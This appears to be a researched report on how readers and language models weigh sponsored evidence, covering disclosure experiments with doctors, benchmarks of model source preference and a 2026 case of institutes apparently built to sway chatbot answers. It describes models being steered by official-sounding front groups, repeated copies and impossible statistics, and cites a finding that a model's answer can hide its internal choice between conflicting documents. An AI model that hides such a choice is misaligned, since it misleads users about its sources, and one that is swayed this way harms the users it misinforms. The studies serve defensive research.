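| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% |

In the middle row, a half-benevolent, paid doctor recommends A with probability 0.98 if A is better and 0.5 if B is better, so the likelihood ratio is about 2, compared with 7.4 without the payment. Oktar and colleagues describe this as explaining away. A wet window suggests rain, but less so once someone notices that the sprinkler is on, even if the sprinkler runs at random times. The payment is similarly a second explanation for the advice. It makes little difference when the doctor is very benevolent. If the half-benevolent, paid doctor recommended B instead, the patient should be over 96% sure that B was better.

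Oktar and colleagues tested the model by asking 77 Americans to imagine a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommending a credit card for a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Trust fell as the bonus rose, but it fell less when participants thought the recommender cared about them. When a stranger stood to gain, participants rated the card below neutral, meaning they took the advice as a sign that the card was worse than others. In the model's simulations, a wholly selfish speaker's advice is worthless but never counts against the card.

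*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) extended the test to 626 people and added scenarios about estate agents and doctors. Average ratings across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. But a much cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained individual ratings just as well as the model, and each accounted for only about a third of the variation in those ratings. The experiment therefore could not show whether people were reasoning as the model describes or had simply learned to trust anyone on commission less.

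A second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations by making the adviser and the listener gain together. The two now split the card's bonus equally, and the drug company paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Participants trusted the recommendation more when the adviser's incentive was larger. The model again matched the averages (a correlation of 0.96 in each scenario), while the crude rule predicted a change in the wrong direction. The scenarios explained the shared interest, and the researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood it. People can evidently reason about shared incentives when someone points them out, but they may not notice them unprompted.

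The model represents shared interests with a number ρ, which runs from −1, where whatever benefits the speaker hurts the listener, to 1, where the two always gain together. If ρ is 0.4 and the listener knows only that the speaker gains from an option, the chance that it is also good for the listener is 70%. At −0.4 the chance is 30%, and it becomes reasonable to be as distrustful as the participants were of strangers. A funding disclosure identifies the company but does not give ρ, which can vary between the same company's claims. A carmaker that must pay for every failed gearbox under warranty has good reason to test gearboxes honestly, but its statements about a risk that no customer could trace back to the company deserve more suspicion.

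Oktar's model fits sponsored research imperfectly. It covers recommendations that a speaker can make regardless of the facts, whereas a sponsored paper usually reports real data and misleads by omission. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues have built a Bayesian model of that situation. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Oktar's model also leaves out competence, although a manufacturer may know more about its product than anyone else. The model is still precise enough to serve as a benchmark, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to test language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*

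### What readers do with a disclosure

Several experiments have tested how doctors weigh sponsored evidence. The best known is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, which Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. They approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. According to the Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three abstracts about invented drugs: lampytinib for high blood fats, bondaglutaraz for diabetes and provasinab for angina. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and what its funding line said. The line named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), named one of the twelve largest drug companies, or was absent.

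The doctors recognised rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe based on them. But at the same level of rigour, they found industry-funded trials less credible and were less willing to act on them. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials labelled as NIH-funded.

Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that rigour, not funding, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility. NEJM ran an editorial titled "Believe the data". A contributor to the journal's blog defended the doctors in *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

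The doctors had the stronger argument, at least about whether to discount company-funded trials. An abstract can describe the blinding and the sample size, but it cannot show whether a company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. The Incidental Economist makes this point and adds that a list of scandals does not show how large the discount should be, or that publicly funded trials are free of similar problems. It also reports, "for irony's sake only", that three of the nine researchers had themselves received payments from drug companies or their trade association.

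The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, so some may have shown the scepticism they thought the researchers expected. In two later experiments, researchers concealed the purpose and found no clear effect.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used 75 real abstracts of industry-funded trials that favoured the drug. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Naming the funder raised average confidence by 0.2 points compared with no disclosure, while naming the funder and disclosing the authors' conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the study to detect only a large effect, and the confidence interval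 for full disclosure ran from a drop of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4, so full disclosure may still lower confidence moderately.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic, vinquerine. Half the versions disclosed funding from a fictitious drug company, and half reported that vinquerine worked better than an established drug. Among the 395 psychiatrists who finished the survey, the average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same psychiatrists gave 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, but they did not apply that belief to the abstract.

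The psychiatrists rated the positive result less credible than the negative one (4.29 against 5.10). By the likelihood argument, the funder's name should have widened this gap by making the positive result less credible and the negative one more so. Tijdink and colleagues tested for this interaction and found no sign of it. The psychiatrists seem to have discounted all positive results equally. That is sensible in a literature that favours positive results, but it doesn't take into account who funded the study.

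Stronger disclosures have produced larger effects. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave hospital clinicians one of two descriptions of an invented antidepressant study. Those told that the lead investigator had several conflicts of interest rated the study about 31% less credible than those whose description mentioned none. Their odds of recommending the drug were about one-sixth as high, although the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.03 to nearly 0.9.

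The prominence of the disclosures could explain the results of all four experiments. Kesselheim's doctors knew what the study was about and could compare three abstracts with different funding lines, and Lacasse and Leo's clinicians read about several conflicts at once. The French and Dutch doctors saw one abstract with a line or two about money, as they would in practice. The experiments also differed in country, specialty and drug, so this remains a guess. People who are not doctors can also express more concern about financial ties than their decisions reflect. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises earlier work in which research participants said they worried about researchers' financial ties, but were not much less likely to enrol in a trial when told of them.

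### When disclosure makes the advice worse

All these experiments held the text constant and changed only the label, but in practice an adviser may also react to the disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and some of the estimators they advised knew this. These advisers inflated their figures more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little, and their guesses ended up higher than those of estimators who didn't know.

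Cain and colleagues gave two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person had been warned. Others may have exaggerated strategically, to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports their later experiments on both mechanisms.

As for the estimators, Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, points to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number seen beforehand, even a plainly irrelevant one. In one demonstration, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it. Their later guesses at the actual year, 451, moved towards that sum. An adviser's inflated figure can similarly affect an estimator who knows it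 is inflated. Many patients also accept that payments influence doctors in general, but few can imagine that payments influence their own doctor.

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three such lines of work. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found less bias when advisers were reminded of a professional norm to put clients first.

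Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many recommended figures outside it, so the feedback exposed them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who chose to punish could be certain that an adviser who had given bad advice would be penalized. Real doctors who overprescribe a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it, and it is hard to prove that they don't. Cain is defending his own results here, although the article declares no conflicts of interest, which is accurate if the term covers only financial ones. But Church and Kuang had already conceded much the same limitation. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers could build reputations and compete for clients. It concludes that mandatory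 disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where such competition exists.

Published research is closer to Cain's coin-jar experiment than to the experiments with quick feedback. Publishers and institutes have reputations to lose, but readers seldom find out whether a particular paper misled them. Monsanto's emails about the glyphosate review became public only 17 years after the review appeared.

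Some of the harm from disclosure depends on a personal relationship. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pressed to follow advice they distrusted, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decline in private, as anyone reading a web page can. A funding label that someone else adds after publication also cannot make the existing text more biased. But sponsors who expected such labels would have the same reason to exaggerate as the advisers with the coin jars, and the claim could still influence a reader who saw the label.

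## What language models do with source labels and motives

Language models can discount advice from someone who stands to gain, at least when a short scenario names the adviser and the payment. They do this much less reliably with real advertisements and long documents. Most experiments concern advisers, news outlets and anonymous users, so the evidence on research funding is largely indirect.

### Advice, spying and sponsored videos

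Wu and colleagues first tested whether a model distinguishes advice from information that nobody meant it to have. Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the number of blue circles and the number of yellow ones. One player got easy pictures, and the other got harder pictures with the same answers. After making a first guess, the player with the harder picture saw either advice that the other player chose to send or the other player's own answer, which the player had "spied", and could then revise the guess. In some games the players shared a reward, and in others they competed for it, which gave the adviser a reason to mislead.

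GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both parts. Both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people do, and they moved further when the players shared the reward. Asking the models to reason in writing first made them move further in every condition. In three of four cases they went more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people went 34% for advice and 37% for spied answers.

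The researchers then gave ten models the 16 combinations of adviser and reward that Oktar and colleagues had shown people, in scenarios about finance, property and medicine. In separate conversations, they asked each model how trustworthy the advisers were, how good the rewards were for the advisers, and how good the recommended option was. They put the model's own answers about trust and reward into Oktar's formulas to calculate how good the option should seem. The score is the correlation between these calculated ratings and the model's actual ratings. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together.

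GPT-4o scored 0.91, and the other three leading non-reasoning models scored between 0.79 and 0.88. Their ratings also correlated with people's at 0.92 or more. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the adviser addressed the model itself, but −0.14 when a user asked for help with the same recommendation, which is the usual situation for a chatbot. Three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

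These scores measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. A model could score close to 1 by trusting every dishonest adviser, distrusting every honest one, and adjusting its product ratings to match. Another model that ignored the adviser and judged a product correctly from its specifications could score close to 0.

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand and product names. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the product ratings and the predictions of Oktar's formulas ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, so the formulas explained less than 4% of the variation in the ratings. Adding a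 sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all twelve correlations, eight of them significantly. The highest was GPT-4o's 0.31, which leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra material in a real transcript distracts the models. In one condition, GPT-4o scored 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because six of its 24 correlations are zero to fourteen decimal places. Real data almost never produce that, so the formulas probably predicted nearly the same rating for every advertisement in those groups.

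The two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to distraction. In the scenarios, a model rated all 16 combinations of adviser and reward in one conversation, so it could compare them, as Kesselheim's doctors could compare three abstracts with different funding lines. It rated each video in a separate conversation. The rewards in the scenarios also varied widely, while every YouTube channel had a sponsor, and correlations tend to fall when the inputs vary less. The drop in correlation from around 0.9 to below 0.2 therefore probably exaggerates how much worse the models reason about real advertisements.

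### Names, popularity and repetition

The models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Later researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of which sources a model follows when nobody mentions motives. Earlier work on conflicting documents had largely left the source out. Wan and colleagues (2024), for example, examined how a document's relevance and style affect whether models find it convincing, but did not examine the effect of its source.

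Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how sources affect the answers of 13 open-weight models. The models saw two tables about the same fictional person, building or product that disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality or a budget, and had to choose between the two values. The researchers built 7,440 of these conflicts and showed each with and without sources. The sources, also invented, were government offices (such as a town's civil registry), local newspapers, ordinary people's names and random social media usernames.

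A model's preference for a source is measured by how much an answer's probability changes when the sources appear. If a model gives answer A a 50% probability without sources, and 60% when a government office supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the office is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the starting probability corrects for how likely the model already was to choose A, and showing the tables in both orders removes most of the effect of position.

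Every model preferred a table with any named source to one marked as having no source. Government offices ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An academic title, which people tend to find persuasive, had only a weak effect.

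The offices and newspapers were fictional, so the models had no record of their accuracy and could only respond to how the names sounded. Sponsors also choose a front group's name for its sound. Tobacco companies called one body the Center for Indoor Air Research, and the American Petroleum Institute's planners proposed a Global Climate Science Data Center. Schuster and colleagues did not test research centres or citizens' coalitions, so how much such names help is unknown, but the preference for official-sounding names favours sponsors.

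Repetition mattered even more. The researchers set a government office's table against the same contrary claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| In two identical tables, both from the same user | 30 points |
| In one table that named two users | 6 points |

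All the models switched from the government office to social media in both versions with two tables, but they stayed with the office when one table named two users. They responded to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. A careful reader would do the opposite, because a second independent witness adds evidence, unlike a second copy. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore their original preferences.

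A sponsor can easily get a claim repeated, as the copied passage about the bicycle brand and the news coverage of Bayer's bee campaign showed. A front group can combine the two advantages by issuing a report under an official-sounding name and having other sites copy it.

Real systems could perform better or worse than Schuster's experiment suggests. The models tested chose from fixed answers without writing out their reasoning, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial models. The conflicting claims also concerned details that the models could not check against what they knew.

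Commercial models did poorly on a related test with real news outlets. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news outlet had given a figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was either the true value or that value multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers combined several published ratings to measure reliability.

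The models made little use of an outlet's reliability, moving only slightly further for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between reliability and the size of the move was between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on the model. When two outlets were compared on the same question, models moved further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability (0.07 against 0.03), although both effects were tiny.

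Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at using source reliability. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when offered a wrong one, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its correlation with reliability was only 0.03. That low correlation is partly justified, since a model with the correct answer should keep it whatever the outlet, but this reasoning applies less to questions the model got wrong. Across all models and trials, wrong answers moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of trials against 21.3%).

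Ashkinaze's and Schuster's tests required models to make different distinctions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model can tell a government office from a random username by name alone, because they are different kinds of source, but telling two news outlets apart requires knowing their records. Schuster's models also received both sources at once, while Ashkinaze's received one at a time. A front group is hard to detect because its name suggests a credible kind of source and a chatbot may have no other source to compare it with.

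### Rating a source as bad and using it anyway

Language models often have more information about a source than their answers reflect. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured this by asking models to rate an outlet's reliability before revising their answers. These ratings correlated with published ratings at 0.41, so they were partly accurate. But the size of the revisions correlated with the models' own ratings at only 0.46. The failure therefore comes partly from models' limited information about outlets and partly from how little they use it. Asking for the rating helped, raising the correlation between revision size and published reliability to 0.09.

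Ahdritz and Kleiman found the same gap with documents that no careful researcher would rely on, such as fan fiction, posts from the anonymous forum 4chan and unsigned conspiratorial texts. They set three tasks and told the model in each one to ignore untrustworthy sources. In the first, only a bad source contained an answer to the question, so the model should have said it didn't know. In the second, a good and a bad source gave different answers. In the third, the model was given a good and a bad source and had to write a summary using only the good one. The last two tasks also used Reddit posts as the weaker source. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the sources.

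| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a bad source has the answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| A good and a bad source disagree | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Summarise without the bad source | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

The reasoning model o3 usually chose the better source when two disagreed, but when it had only a bad source, it repeated that source almost every time. Sponsors often publish on questions that nobody else has answered, such as which of eight brands of liver tablets is best. A model may then find only promotional pages, so its ability to prefer a better source doesn't help.

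Ahdritz and Kleiman's examples show how a model can fail to act on its own warning about a source. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a fan fiction story was not a factual source and that it should use the story only if another document supported it. No other document did, but it still drafted a sentence about grants from the story, and its final summary named the story's fictional "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

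Newer models still have this problem when they act on advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, which knew the right answer, sent them either helpful or deliberately misleading suggestions.

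Without advice, the models' average success rates were between 67% and 74%. Misleading advice lowered success by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20. In a modified version of the experiment, researchers asked each model to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1 before seeing where it led. Misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models could tell bad advice from good when asked, but often followed the bad advice anyway.

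The experiment had only four website tasks, ten shopping tasks and ten coding tasks, so the rankings of individual models mean little. The largest drop, 75 points for Claude Opus 4.8, was on the four website tasks. The overall drop is more convincing because it appeared in every model. But the adviser was trying to cause harm, which is a different problem from a sponsor whose claims may well be true.

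A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points but lost 16 when the advice was good. Robinson and colleagues got better results with a procedure that rated the suggested action separately and chose an action without showing the model the adviser's words. This procedure recovered 36 points but lost 17 when the advice was good.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined answers based on two contradictory documents and found that a model can settle on one internally while its answer shows no sign of the conflict. Someone who reads only the answer would not learn that the other document disagreed, let alone that a sponsor had paid for the one the model used.

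### Evidence that looks scientific

Sponsored research usually comes with methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and models give these features a lot of weight. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied how one analyst presented an estimate and measured how far the model moved towards it. If the other sources average 80%, the analyst says 50% and the model answers 65%, the model has moved halfway and scores 0.5.

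A bare figure from the analyst had little influence when the other three sources disagreed. Adding a plausible description of the method produced most of the total effect on the models, and valid statistics added to it. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. In one example, the analyst had studied 2,400 customers and gave a confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, which would have required data on millions. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time the researchers asked it to review the claim alone, but in the group chats its average score was nearly the same with impossible statistics (0.67) as with valid ones (0.68).

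Jargon from the wrong field made a claim only slightly more persuasive to the models than the bare claim. The models seem to have recognised a suitable method but failed to check whether it could have produced the reported numbers.

Pradhan and Goley, who work at Amazon, also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for, which no real system would know in advance. They conclude that the checklist made the models generally sceptical instead of selective. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging for three models, whose scores fell more for impossible statistics than for valid ones (0.22 versus 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.39 versus 0.18 for Opus 4.5, and 0.45 versus 0.30 for Sonnet 4.5). In the other three, the checklist left the influence of impossible statistics almost unchanged or increased it.

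This matters for industry research because, as Cochrane found, sponsored trials do well on standard quality checks. A model that responds mainly to well-described methods would give such a trial full weight. Even a careful model, which might catch an impossible confidence interval, could not detect a weak competitor drug or a missing trial from the statistics.

A model also has to judge how much a sound result should change its belief. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this with real biological data. The model reads a hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. It then sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a held-out experiment that tested the hypothesis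 directly. The benchmark has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 2,000 in each of three fields for testing.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the higher probability to the true one about three times in four. But their probabilities were so far off that their overall accuracy was no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

Igoe and colleagues also compared each change in a model's belief with the change that the outcomes justified. They express a change as the factor by which a result multiplies the odds, the same quantity as the likelihood ratio for a sponsored report. Their measure, β (beta), is 1 if a model's changes are the right size on average and below 1 if it overreacts. If a model with a β of 0.13 quadruples its odds after a result, it should have multiplied them by only 4^0.13, or about 1.2. Starting from 50%, the model goes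 to 80% when it should have gone to about 54%.

Every model overreacted to some extent. Qwen3, a smaller open model, scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained for this task scored 0.89, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between. The researchers work for Edison Scientific, which developed the trained version, so they have an interest in its doing well, but they released the data and the model for others to check.

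The study did not vary who had produced or paid for the results. But if models overreact in the same way to published papers, they would give a sponsor's favourable study too much weight even before anyone considered the funding. Several sponsored studies in a row would increase the error. Igoe and colleagues mention conflicts of interest as something researchers could test with the same method.

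### The missing test of a funding statement

A brief search of preprints found no experiment that changes only a study's stated funder or competing-interest statement and measures how a language model responds. One may exist in the medical literature, which the search did not cover. Researchers have run several such experiments on doctors, but the results for models come from tests that change something else.

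Pradhan and Goley came closest. In half of their chats, the analyst added a sentence revealing a personal stake, such as having used the same model when recommending the company as an investment. The reader has to infer the conflict of interest, which is professional and involves no funder. Their main results average over the chats with and without that sentence. The drug-advertising test that Shryock reported involved commercial influence, but it compared answers with and without an advertisement, so the promotional text changed along with the label.

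Researchers could adapt the designs of two studies from late 2026. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) gives models acting as shopping and search agents the same results with the sources' names visible, hidden or shown only in the web address. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tests whether a statement about how the authors used AI could change which papers a conference accepts. Six AI reviewers fill in the conference's review form for papers in which only that statement varies. Replacing it with a funding statement would provide much of the missing experiment on how models respond to funding disclosures.

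Such an experiment could use 200 abstracts about invented drugs, so that no model could remember real results. Each abstract would have a favourable and an unfavourable version, with one line that varied. The likelihood argument predicts how much each version should change a model's assessment, compared with a line of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the conference where the researchers presented the work.

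| Funding line | After a favourable result | After an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| A public research council | About as far | About as far |
| The drug's maker | Less far | As far or further |
| The maker of a rival drug | As far or further | Less far |
| No line at all | Slightly less far, since a sponsor may be hidden | About as far |

The rival company is the most informative case. A model that had merely learned to distrust the word "company" would discount both companies' studies whatever they found, while one that considered each company's motives would discount only the results that suited the funder. Oktar and colleagues similarly separated two explanations of people's behaviour by giving the adviser and the listener a shared interest.

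The researchers would ask the model how likely the drug is to work, before and after it reads the abstract, and calculate the change in odds. In a fresh conversation, they would give the model the same abstract and a patient's ordinary question about the drug, then record whether it recommends the drug and whether it mentions the funding. Both measures are necessary because models often rate a source as poor and then use it anyway. The researchers would present the abstract alone in some trials and with three other documents in others, because models do better when they can compare. In half of the trials, they would replace the abstract with a full-length article that has the funding line at the end, to test whether the model overlooks the line in a longer text.

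With the irrelevant line, this makes 8,000 combinations per model, far fewer than the roughly 50,000 trials per model that Ashkinaze and colleagues ran. The results would show whether a model discounts in the right direction, but not whether it discounts by the right amount, because invented drugs have no true effect to compare with. Oostrom's antidepressant trials would provide a measured sponsorship effect for that comparison, but they are published, and a model may already have learned what later research found.

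## Institutes invented for chatbots and the signs that exposed them

In August 2026 two new research institutes drew investigators' attention. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy publishes reports for the Israeli government and discloses this at the foot of each page. The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" in Israel, but OpenAI found accounts in Russia promoting it. Both have official-sounding names, and language models tend to favour sources with such names. There is fairly strong evidence that Hanover wrote its reports for chatbots, but nobody has shown that Burke did.

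### The Hanover Institute

Hanover began publishing on 6 August and had more than 100 reports online within about ten days, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*. No report names an author. Many titles are questions someone might type into a chatbot, such as "What Caused the Displacement of Palestinians in 1948?" Politico first reported that a New York media company called Piro ran the site for Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam, through the German branch of the advertising group Havas.

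Piro's contracts are public because US law requires companies that do publicity for foreign governments to register and file them. The first work order, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 30 April 2026 and worth $900,000. It is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", and its largest item is $400,000 for making videos, though Responsible Statecraft wrote that Piro had "received" the $900,000 for its work. In July Piro disclosed another order, worth $100,000 over two months, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry, a description that fits Hanover better.

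The Jerusalem Post found that the filings do not show how much of the money Piro actually received or how much of it went to Hanover. They also do not name Hanover's researchers or founder, or any other websites the pilot may have paid for. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Piro was still filing new material under the arrangement on 4 September, after the publicity.

Hanover says on its website that it is government-funded and therefore does not claim to be "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Hanover defends the missing names by saying that "a finding should stand or fall on its sources" and that the subject attracts harassment. Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder of Piro, told Politico that the firm's job was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record".

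Whether this counts as hidden funding depends on how a reader encounters the material. A visitor who scrolls to the bottom of the page will find LaPam's name below the list of sources, a newsletter form and the site's menus. Extraction software that drops footers would remove the name, and someone reading a chatbot's answer might never learn that a government paid for the source.

Hanover's sources are real, but its figures also need checking against them. The Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) cites five studies, warns that four are preprints, and separates what models do unprompted from what users can force out of them. Its main figures come from a 2024 study by Saeed and colleagues. The opening paragraph gives the success rate of attempts to make six models produce biased content as between 0% and 76%, "averaging 75.7%" across eight categories. Six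 rates in that range, one of them zero, cannot average more than 63%. The range is for antisemitic content only, where the average is 51%, while 75.7% is the average for all eight categories.

The omission is more serious than the muddled average. Saeed and colleagues compared models' bias against Arabs with their bias against Westerners, but Hanover's writers mention Arabs only once, in the study's title in their list of sources.

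Some of Hanover's reports go against its sponsor. In one, the writers call foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has promoted that explanation. Under the likelihood argument, a sponsored report deserves extra belief when it contradicts the sponsor. But it may also help the sponsor by making the other hundred reports look more impartial.

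### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". Their users wrote in Russian, disguised their location, and asked for social media posts, mostly in English, with no linguistic clues to their Russian origin. Many of the posts promoted the Burke Institute, whose website gave a street address in Israel and featured a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts.

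OpenAI's investigators reviewed 36 articles linked to the Burke institute's listed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The institute's site credited some of them to the wrong people. Kate Hooper and two colleagues at the Migration Policy Institute wrote one article on migration, but the site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and added Howell's photograph.

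OpenAI suspects the site was trying to look legitimate and hide where its content came from. In this example, the similar names also suggest a careless match. The site changed the credit to Hooper after OpenAI published its findings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, writes that all 34 articles had the wrong authors, but OpenAI reported wrong authors for only some of them.

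Journalists then contacted the experts. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with the institute. Two other listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before it was founded. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three more, all current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt's employer, had never heard of Burke. The institute also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

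In an unsigned statement, the institute "strongly rejects" the allegations. The Jerusalem Post quotes the institute's description of an open-access library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". That would explain why articles were copied, but not why they carried the wrong names. The institute also argued that other people's use of its publications is not evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose", which is true because anyone can promote a website.

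A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were connected. It also did not identify a funder. The evidence that Burke copied articles and listed people without their knowledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Russians own or fund it.

Outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind OpenAI's findings, and the company has an interest in showing that it catches abuse and that its product played only a small part. OpenAI says its models did not write the articles on Burke's site, but according to the summary above Brandt's article, the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute. Meta partly corroborated OpenAI's findings when it disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, but it started from information OpenAI had shared. Meta also reported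 that the operators had tried to place made-up papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

Few people saw most of the posts, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A chatbot could find papers on academic hosting sites through search, but neither OpenAI nor Brandt reports a chatbot citing Burke.

### What the sponsors intended and what chatbots did

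Generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting chatbots to cite particular web pages, is legal and mostly serves ordinary businesses. It works through retrieval and does not alter the model, as CTech notes in its account of Hanover. Press reports often call the Israeli campaigns "LLM poisoning", but that term properly means planting harmful text in a model's training data.

The clearest evidence of intent comes from a different Israeli contract. Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reproduces the opening of an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site into Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X. Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, promised in an agreement with Israel to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month, which suggests that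 people were not the intended readers.

The $46.5 million contract covers both efforts to influence chatbots and paid media campaigns that must reach at least 50 million impressions a month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*.

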